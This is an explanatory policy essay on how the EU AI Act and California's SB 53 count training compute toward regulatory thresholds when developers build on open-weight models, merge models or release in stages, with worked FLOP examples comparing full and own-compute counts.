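# How AI rules should count training compute when developers reuse open models or release in stages

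## What does an AI rule count when it counts training compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Several laws use training compute to identify the models that deserve the closest attention. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and California has one at 10^26.

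A threshold like this is easy to apply when one company trains one model from scratch and then releases it. But developers often download models that somebody else trained and train them further, and companies often release successive versions of the same line of work. In these cases, a rule has to specify whose operations count and when the count starts.

### Models that start from other models

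A model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which is the arrangement in which the computer combines them. Training sets the parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which the developer exposes the model to a large amount of data and the parameters change slightly at each step. For language models, the first and traditionally largest stage is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous body of text. Most of a model's general abilities come from this stage.

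Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can resume training from it, even years later or on different data.

A developer can start from an existing model, called the base model, and train it further in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call these later stages post-training. A model is open-weight if its original developer has put the parameters online for anyone to download, even if the licence restricts how they can be used. Anyone who downloads the parameters gets the results of all the earlier training without paying for it.

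Compute in this sense is the total number of operations, not the number per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly a thousand A100s running for a year, and 10^26 FLOP would take roughly ten thousand.

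### Why legislators use it

Legislators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow. Nobody can measure that before the model exists, and measuring it afterwards is slow and contentious. Rules use training compute as a proxy because of the scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises along with parameters and data. Lower prediction error translates less predictably into practical ability. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Still, more compute has generally meant a more capable model.

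Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before a large training run, because they reserve chips and plan budgets in advance. EU law relies on such estimates. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of foreseeing that it will cross 10^25 FLOP, and that deadline can fall well before the model is finished.

Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities, small firms and individual researchers without needing a written exemption. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) states this aim explicitly in its opening findings, which include the need to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

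The main objection is that compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Developers now get much of their improvement from training models to reason at length, from data and guidance from other models, and from tools added after training. A model could therefore stay well under a threshold and still have the abilities the threshold was meant to catch.

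This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the number to judge a model, but less so for anyone who uses it only to select models for closer review. Epoch AI wrote its critique with policy staff at Google DeepMind, a company with a stake in these rules, but still expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine which precautions a developer must take. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would use the number only to find the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time. Their study for the Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds*, shares a title and an author with Heim and Koessler's paper.

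### Two ways to get the number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two methods of estimation. One works from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The approximation holds for large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

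The Commission's first worked example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Size alone is a poor guide to compute. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the previous model, but its compute total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

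The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend a lot of time waiting for data. For an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 30% utilisation instead would lower the estimate to about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

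The Commission accepts this kind of imprecision. A developer may use any method as long as the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and it must record its assumptions. A developer could thus report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model whose true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's main threshold of 10^25. A margin of that size won't matter for most models, since thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart, but it matters to a developer aiming to stay just below one.

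Either formula requires a decision about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, so leaving it out changed little. Downstream developers also fine-tune the same model so often that constant re-measurement seemed impractical. The argument from size has since weakened. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. By then Erben and colleagues, including Heim, were recommending that regulators count by default everything that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The field is changing quickly, and they note that their recommendations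 would probably have been different a year earlier.

The EU and California both count later training as well as the first run. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It excludes safety testing, other diagnostics, and exploratory experiments that produce only knowledge for the researchers. For models below 10^25, it applies a lower threshold and counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

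### The thresholds in force

The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether something is a "general-purpose AI model". Above it, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the category. The figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.

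The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, unless the developer can persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong for that model. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 but kept this threshold, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows. The same article requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose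 models began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations in its definition of a "frontier model". Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when they deploy it, and heavier duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. A federal order under President Biden also used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it.

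### Base compute, added compute and the two counts

Let B be the base compute, the training compute already used for the model a developer starts from. Let M be the added compute, which the developer uses on top of B. Let T be the threshold.

A *full count* compares B + M with T. An *own-compute count* compares only M with T if the base model was openly available. Otherwise, for instance when the base was the developer's own unreleased checkpoint, it also compares B + M with T.

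Suppose the Commission's model with 3.8 billion parameters were free to download, and a second developer trained it on another 1.5 trillion tokens. B is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same formula gives about 3.4 × 10^22 for M. If T is 10^23, the full count of 1.1 × 10^23 puts the new model over the threshold, while the own-compute count of 3.4 × 10^22 is only about a third of it.

| | Figure compared with T | Over 10^23? |
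|---|---|---|
| Full count | B + M ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Own-compute count | M ≈ 3.4 × 10^22 | No |

The counts give different results whenever M alone does not exceed T but B + M does. This cannot happen with a model trained from scratch, because B is zero. The legislators' reasons for using compute fit together in that case, since the developer paid for the same operations that made the model capable. When a newcomer starts from a downloaded base, the model's capability depends on both B and M, but the newcomer paid only for M.

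The two counts differ most when B is already above T. Someone who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model on a single A100 for a week adds at most 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. An unadjusted full count puts that person over the threshold along with the company that built the base model. An own-compute count leaves that person out, but it also leaves out a well-funded laboratory that adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the same base.

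A developer can also build on its own earlier open model. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a model and publishes the weights. Some months later it resumes training from that checkpoint, spends another 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result. Training the second model took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so under a full count it exceeds a threshold T of 10^25. Under an own-compute count, applied literally, neither release exceeds T, because the base was openly available and only the second 8 × 10^24 counts towards the second model. The company may have released the first version because it was good and there was no reason to wait, which is ordinary staged release, or it may have timed that release to stay under the threshold, which is splitting, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

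## Should the compute behind a downloaded open model count?

Whether to count the base model's training compute depends on the purpose of the count. It should be included if total compute is used to estimate what the finished model can do, but not if the total is used to estimate the developer's resources or what the developer adds to the capabilities everyone already has.

The EU's main threshold, T, is 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, the original training compute, B, is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A second company then downloads the model and trains it on another 6.7 trillion tokens, which adds about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (M). The full count is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, while the own-compute count is M alone, less than half the threshold.

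It helps to compare this company with two others that train from scratch. One trains the same design on all 20 trillion tokens. The other has only 4 × 10^24 FLOP of compute available.

| | Full count | Own-compute count |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 (over) | 1.2 × 10^25 (over) |
| Downloaded base of 8 × 10^24, plus 4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 (over) | 4 × 10^24 (under) |
| From scratch, 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 (under) | 4 × 10^24 (under) |

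The two counts differ in which developers they treat as alike. The full count treats a developer that builds on a downloaded model like a company that used the same total compute to train its own, since their models should be about equally capable if the data and methods were similar. The own-compute count treats it like a company with the same compute budget. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue that fairness favors comparing by capability, because models with the same capabilities should get the same treatment, whichever technique produced them.

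Counting the downloaded model's compute is the more natural reading of the EU's threshold, because the AI Act uses compute to presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", not to measure the size of the company. California has a separate revenue test for its heavier duties, so it doesn't need to rely on compute alone to spare small firms.

### The case for leaving the base out

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the compute behind a downloaded open model should not count. Their first principle would count everything technical that a developer spends on a project, including training branches that it later abandons, but they exempt the compute behind "open resources that developers obtain for free from others".

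Under this rule, the developer must still count its own training and data work, anything it buys, its queries to other companies' models, and work it outsources to partners. Companies in a formal partnership count as one developer. Suppose the downloader in the example also spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on abandoned branches, and its paid queries to a commercial model used another 1.5 × 10^24. Its total would be 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold without counting any of B.

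Casper and colleagues give two reasons for the exemption. Records of what went into open models and datasets are incomplete, so developers often can't find out how much compute was used. And because anyone can download these resources, they provide "a zero-effort floor for widely available capabilities".

The principle covers both money and compute, but it fits money better. A free download costs the developer nothing, so a count of the developer's costs excludes it almost by definition. The operations used to train the downloaded model still shaped the new model's parameters, whoever paid for them.

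### If nobody knows the figure

An own-compute count is easier to apply because a developer can read M off its own logs, while B depends on somebody else's disclosures. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) called compute an "imperfect proxy" but still the best metric for legal certainty. The Commission wanted a criterion that developers could easily check, and B doesn't meet that requirement when a developer can't find the figure. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft, points out that the EU's draft code of practice would have the original developer disclose its compute to the authorities but not to the companies building on its model.

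This is a good reason to allow estimates, but a weaker reason to enter zero. Casper and colleagues accept estimates for paid queries to closed models, where an outsider may know neither the number of parameters nor the hardware. Compute is easier to estimate for an open-weight model because anyone can count its parameters. If the developer has also stated the number of training tokens, the formula gives an estimate. Where only the authorities know B, they could add it themselves or publish it.

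Some base models will have no usable record of their training compute, so a rule needs a default for them. For a related test, the European Commission has companies use a figure derived from the legal threshold when they can neither learn nor estimate the base model's compute. Entering zero only for undocumented models would reward developers for choosing the base models with the worst records.

The argument from missing records is stronger for data than for weights. A large collection of web text may contain the output of many models, and nobody could trace the compute behind each passage. A developer that starts from downloaded weights, however, normally knows which model it downloaded. Casper and colleagues exempt open models and open data on the same principle, but a rule could exempt the data and still count the weights.

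### Does the open base set a floor?

The floor argument is about risk rather than convenience. If a model is free to download, requiring one user to run safety evaluations doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A company that republishes the base model unchanged adds nothing to what a malicious person could already do. On this view, the abilities that anyone can already download are a floor, and a regulator should care about how far the new model rises above it. The compute used to train the base model produced only the floor, so it shouldn't count.

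The own-compute count doesn't measure how much a model improves on what anyone can already download. It is 4 × 10^24 operations for both the downloader and the company that trained from scratch on the small budget. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law in which prediction error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. By that law, the small-budget model has about 11% more error than the open base, so it adds nothing to what was already available, while the downloader's model has about 6% less. These figures are rough, and error is only a loose guide to practical ability. But the same number of operations clearly achieves different things from different starting points, and the own-compute count leaves out the starting point.

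The full count also has a problem with floors. If somebody publishes an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a model trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP probably falls below the floor of widely available capabilities, but both counts still put it over the threshold. If widely available capabilities need no oversight, that model should be exempt too.

The floor argument therefore supports raising T for everybody as open models improve, rather than subtracting B only for the companies that download them. Erben and colleagues similarly list society's adaptation to known capabilities as one reason a threshold might need to rise. They recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, partly because the lower figure would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

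A floor also gives a regulator little information about models just above it. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Lawyers writing on Technology's Legal Edge, a DLA Piper law firm blog, report that they have seen institutions fine-tune open-weight models and quickly change their capabilities materially, even with fairly small datasets.

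Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want special rules for base models that are already over a threshold, since modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model. They do not say what those rules should be.

Results like these are stronger evidence against relying on compute alone than for either counting rule. In the example, adding 2% to the base model's compute gives a full count of 8.16 × 10^24 and an own-compute count of 1.6 × 10^23. A regulator could not tell from either figure that one dangerous skill had improved sharply.

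### The industry brief on combined models

*Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 paper from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, treats compute as a useful proxy for capability until better measures mature. If a developer combines several independently trained models and trains the result further, the Forum would treat the outcome as one model, "with all the resulting computation". If the parts are never trained together, as with a chat model and a separate safety filter, it would count the compute for each part separately.

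The wording is somewhat ambiguous, since "resulting" could refer only to the joint training. But the contrast with the safety filter makes more sense if training the parts jointly means their earlier compute is counted together.

The Forum's brief uses end-to-end training, in which the whole system learns together, to decide whether something is a single model. Partial end-to-end training is enough. Once a combined system passes this test, the natural reading is that the earlier training of its parts counts too. Casper and colleagues overlook the test's role when they object that the Forum would count "only end-to-end training".

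The brief also doesn't support exempting open models, because none of its principles mentions open or pre-existing resources. If anything, its treatment of discarded branches suggests that the base model's compute should count. The Forum excludes compute spent on those branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them, whereas a downloader's final model does include information from the base, since training started from the base's parameters.

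Further training a single base model differs slightly from the case the Forum describes. Still, it would be odd to count base compute when a developer downloads and combines two models but ignore it when the developer downloads only one.

### Small modifiers and open publication

A full count can also impose duties on developers who have done very little training themselves. Suppose a base model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a small firm spends another 2 × 10^23 on it. At Pistillo and Villalobos's rough price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the firm has spent about $200,000. The total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, and if only the total matters, the firm takes on all the duties for a systemic-risk model.

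The industry submission asked the Commission to drop a test that added the compute used to train the base model to the compute used to modify it. It warned that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold, and argued that such small changes were unlikely to raise the risk materially.

If the base model is already over the threshold, a very large number of people could be affected. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training one Llama model with 405 billion parameters took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so under an unadjusted full count every fine-tuned version of it would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

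A rule can meet this objection to a full count by using B + M to decide whether the model is over the threshold, and a separate test of M to decide whether the modifier is responsible for it. A modifier is someone other than the original developer who trains the model further. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest ignoring fine-tuning compute unless it exceeds 15% of the original. Under the Commission's final guidelines, a modifier is normally responsible only if M is more than a third of B.

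Combining the one-third test with a full count puts a minimum on what a responsible modifier has spent:

M > B/3 and B + M > T, so 4M > T and M > T/4

At T = 10^25, the minimum is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $2.5 million of compute at the same price. The small firm is exempt because its M is only 2% of B. The downloader in the main example is covered because its M is half of B and it has spent about $4 million.

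There is less reason to think a full count would deter anyone from publishing a base model. The publisher's own total stays at 8 × 10^24 whatever others do with the weights, so the publisher takes on no new duties. But its model becomes a little less attractive to companies that want to stay under the threshold, which may matter to a publisher that hopes for wide adoption.

The burden is clearer when the downloader wants to release its own model openly. The EU exempts developers of qualifying open-source models from some documentation duties, and exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there, but neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. If the company in the main example releases its model openly, it loses these exemptions under the full count but can keep them under the own-compute count.

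That burdens open development, but it also burdens developers who train from scratch to the same total. The downloader has already saved about $8 million by not training the base model. Counting only the downloader's own compute would give it a legal advantage over those developers as well.

### Between the two counts

Counting only large bases would remove much of the paperwork with little loss of accuracy. If a rule ignored any single base below a tenth of T, the total for a model built on one base would be at most 10^24 FLOP too low. That is well within the 30% error that the Commission already tolerates for a model near the threshold. Erben and colleagues similarly propose that developers shouldn't have to track minor training techniques in detail if together these use less than 20% of the total.

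The cut-off does have to be well below T. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a secondary threshold for fine-tuning, but it applied only to base models that had passed the main threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning a smaller base apparently wouldn't have counted. A rule with the same structure and a main threshold of 10^25 would miss the main example, because neither the 8 × 10^24 nor the 4 × 10^24 exceeds the threshold on its own.

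Counting only recent base models follows the floor argument more closely, since society has had longer to adjust to an older model. Casper and colleagues use recency only to stop a developer from exempting its own new releases. As a general rule, it would produce strange results. With a twelve-month limit, the company in the main example could reduce its count from 1.2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^24 by waiting to start training until the day after the base model's first anniversary, even though the finished model would be the same.

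A regulator could instead discount the base model's compute and compare λB + M with the threshold, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 gives the full count, and setting it to 0 gives the own-compute count for an open base. The model in the main example crosses the 10^25 threshold only if the regulator sets λ above 0.75.

The evidence doesn't support a single value for how much of the original model's compute should count. When developers merge independently trained models, total compute grows faster than capability, which favours a discount. But Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, known as model expansion, saves 20 to 76% of the compute. They want regulators to allow for that saving when applying the threshold, which would raise the count.

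Erben and colleagues change which compute is counted instead of applying a coefficient. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, the full sum is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because the combined model mostly draws on abilities that its components already had. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

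For merged models that share a base, they would count the base once. If two specialist models each add 2 × 10^24 to the same base of 8 × 10^24, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, not the 2 × 10^25 that results from counting the base twice. This second rule is sound because the base training happened only once. Neither rule changes the main example, which has one base and later training that directly updates its parameters.

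A rule could also count B when deciding who must report, but leave it out when deciding who has further duties. The company in the main example would tell the regulator which base it used, how much compute it thinks went into that base, and how much it added. Casper and colleagues come close to this, because they want developers to justify each open-resource exemption in an itemised report that others can audit.

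In the EU, such a report could lead to full duties if the evidence warranted them. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the models the threshold is meant to identify, even when its compute is below the threshold. The weakness is that the duties would begin only when the Commission informed the developer of its decision. If the developer had already published the weights by then, nobody could recall the copies.

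## How do the laws now in force count the weights a developer starts from?

The European Commission counts the compute behind reused weights, including weights that anyone can download. California counts it when deciding whether a model is over the threshold, but perhaps not when deciding whether the developer has any duties. New York and South Korea also use compute thresholds, which raise similar doubts.

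A law can treat the base compute, B, differently for the model and for the developer. A model's total training compute may put it over the threshold even if the company releasing it did little of the training.

### The wording of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if "the cumulative amount of computation ..." exceeds 10^25 FLOP. "Its" refers to the model, and the article does not mention who ran or paid for the computation.

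According to Recital 111, the total covers pre-deployment "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

A full count is the more natural reading of this wording, because the original developer's pre-training and the downloader's later training were both meant to make the model more capable, and both came before anyone deployed the finished model.

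But the downloader could reply that its model is new, because Recital 97 mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune existing models "into new models". If so, its training arguably began when the downloader started work, and any earlier training was of a different model. The word "cumulative" doesn't rule this out, since it could refer to the total for one developer's own pre-training and fine-tuning.

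### The Commission's answer

The European Commission took the opposite view in Annex A.1 of its 2025 guidelines, where it explains what to include in an estimate of training compute. The annex covers models made by merging or averaging the weights of other models, as well as models that integrate existing weights in some other way, "for example through weight initialisation".

Initialisation means setting the parameters' starting values. A developer training from scratch normally starts from random numbers, while one building on a downloaded model starts from that model's parameters. In all these cases, the Commission wants the total to include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights".

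That phrase is clumsy, but "combined model weights" only makes sense if it refers to the weights that went into the combination. If it meant the weights of the finished model, the passage would add nothing, because the Commission has already asked for all compute that directly updates the finished model's parameters. For a model built on one downloaded base, the passage therefore means counting B.

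The annex has no exception for open weights, but it lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. The Commission therefore considered inputs that anyone can obtain, and exempted the data but not the weights. The annex also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation, which makes the inclusion of starting weights more notable.

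The downloader from the previous section adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to an open base of 8 × 10^24. Under the Commission's approach the total is 1.2 × 10^25, so the model is over the threshold. It crosses the threshold halfway through the downloader's run, when the downloader has logged only 2 × 10^24 FLOP of its own.

The downloader can't wait until then to notify the Commission, because the two-week deadline starts when the downloader can foresee the crossing. The Commission expects a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name) to estimate its compute before its large training run begins. This downloader could make that estimate as soon as it had chosen a base model and set a budget.

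The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Two-thirds of the figure the downloader reports would be compute that another company used. The annex gives no default for a base model whose total is unknown, so the downloader has to estimate it.

An honest mistake about the base could bring the reported total below the threshold. If the downloader put B at 5.5 × 10^24 instead of 8 × 10^24, it would report a total of 9.5 × 10^24. The true total would be about 26% higher than its estimate, which is within the 30% margin the Commission allows.

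Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full guidelines. Annex A.1 has no matching exception for the compute that went into those models, so a company that builds on a 2024 model today must count compute that the original developer may not yet have documented.

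### The lower European threshold

It is less clear whether B counts towards the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, the Commission counts only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", not the cumulative total.

The passage on reused weights refers only to the cumulative total. The base model's pre-training updated the parameters the downloader started from, so it might count under the narrower definition too. But a downloader could argue that those updates were to a different model.

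The answer matters for the 3.8-billion-parameter model from the first section, which passes 10^23 after the second developer's extra training only if the base model's compute is counted. It matters less than at 10^25, though, because the lower threshold is only indicative. A model below it may still count as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

### Where the Commission's count is hard to apply

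One difficulty is how to count merged models that share a base. Suppose two developers each take the same open base, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and add 10^24 FLOP, and a third company averages the two resulting models. Counting the shared base once gives a total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the full training history of both models gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

The annex doesn't say which sum to use. The word "cumulative" doesn't require counting the same training twice, so the Commission could adopt Erben and colleagues' rule of counting a shared base once.

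A developer may also reuse only part of a model, for example by removing half the layers from a large language model and training what remains, or by attaching its image-processing component to another model. The Commission's wording covers existing weights without distinguishing between whole models and parts. It gives no method for dividing the original compute between the parts kept and the parts discarded. Counting all the original compute would be simple but would overstate the training behind a small component.

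Some developers publish an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that users add to the base model themselves. Training the adapter may have taken very little compute, but the adapter and base together behave like a fine-tuned model, and their combined training compute includes all of B. Whether B counts depends on whether "the model" means the adapter or the combination.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this kind of uncertainty to the guidelines' lack of a clear definition of an AI model. The paper argues that this makes it unclear who is a provider and whether some modified models escape regulation altogether.

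A company can also make a downloaded model more useful without training it, by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. The added training compute, M, is zero in that case. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares training-compute regimes, finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference, the computation used to run a finished model. The company may have to comply with other rules, but it doesn't move closer to the threshold.

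### Who is responsible in the EU

The Commission's one-third test for modifiers still applies when B is counted, so counting B does not by itself make the downloader responsible. The downloader in the main example meets that test and its model's training compute is over 10^25 FLOP, so it should have the duties for models with systemic risk.

The guidelines don't explicitly address that combination. Their passage on modifiers who take on systemic-risk duties deals with base models that the EU already classes as posing systemic risk. For a base model below the threshold, the result follows from reading the test for modifiers together with Annex A.1.

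The two rules can also leave a model over the threshold with nobody responsible for it. Suppose the open base took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier added 22% of the base's compute, so it normally isn't a provider. The original developer's own model is still at 9 × 10^24, because the Commission does not treat modifications by an unrelated party as part of that developer's work.

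This gap exists for any open base model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below 7.5 × 10^24, a modifier must add more than a third of B to reach the threshold, so the modifier becomes the provider before the model crosses it.

The Commission could still act in such a case, because the one-third figure is only an indication of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that turned an ordinary model into one of the most advanced would presumably count as a significant change. But the modifier would have no simple way of knowing this beforehand.

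Responsibility for a modification can also depend on who controls the weights. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the original developer's servers, that developer may keep control of the weights, and the Commission may regard it as the one making the modification. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of questions and answers from the EU's AI Office, likewise states that responsibility depends on both the level of modification and operational control. Control is easier to determine with open weights, because downloaders control their own copies.

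### How much legal weight the guidelines have

The guidelines don't bind providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that builds on a downloaded model could therefore argue before the court that training began with its own run. The developer would probably lose, because Article 51(2) and recital 111 both fit the Commission's view better, but neither rules out the argument.

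However, providers already have to answer to the Commission. The AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. By then, a company that had left the base model's training compute out of its count would have needed a reason for doing so.

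The Commission appears not to have revised the guidelines since enforcement began. A July 2026 update from Mayer Brown gives two different 2026 dates for them, but the content it describes matches the July 2025 text. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, and could do so without new legislation. It could therefore exempt open weights or set a default for undocumented ones fairly quickly, if the change was compatible with the Act.

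Regulators still depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Such claims would be hard to verify for models built on other companies' weights, because the regulator would have to check at least two training histories.

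### California's counting sentence

California's SB 53 covers reused models in the statute itself. The codified text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes "the original training run" and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

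The words "the developer applies" restrict only the later modifications. The sentence doesn't require the same developer to have done the original training run, so a "preceding foundation model" can be anyone's. The most natural reading is therefore that the base model's compute counts toward whether the new model is a frontier model. In *California's SB 53* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, likewise describes the compute figure as cumulative, covering initial training and later modifications.

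But SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers, and it defines them partly by how much computing power they use. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the technical specifications for a frontier model require.

Suppose a company downloads a base model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. Whether the company is a frontier developer depends on how much of that compute it has "used".

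Under what could be called the *inherited-compute reading*, the base model's training compute counts toward the company's total. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the sentence that adds compute from the original training run. The company has trained a model that meets those specifications, so it is a frontier developer.

On the *own-use reading*, the company has used only the 4 × 10^25 operations it ran itself, so it isn't a frontier developer even though it has produced a frontier model. The base model's developer isn't one either, since it used 8 × 10^25 operations on a model below the threshold, so the law regulates no developer for the frontier model.

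| Base + added compute | Frontier model? | Is the modifier a frontier developer on the inherited-compute reading? | On the own-use reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 × 10^26 + 1.9 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10^25 + 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Which reading of SB 53 is better?

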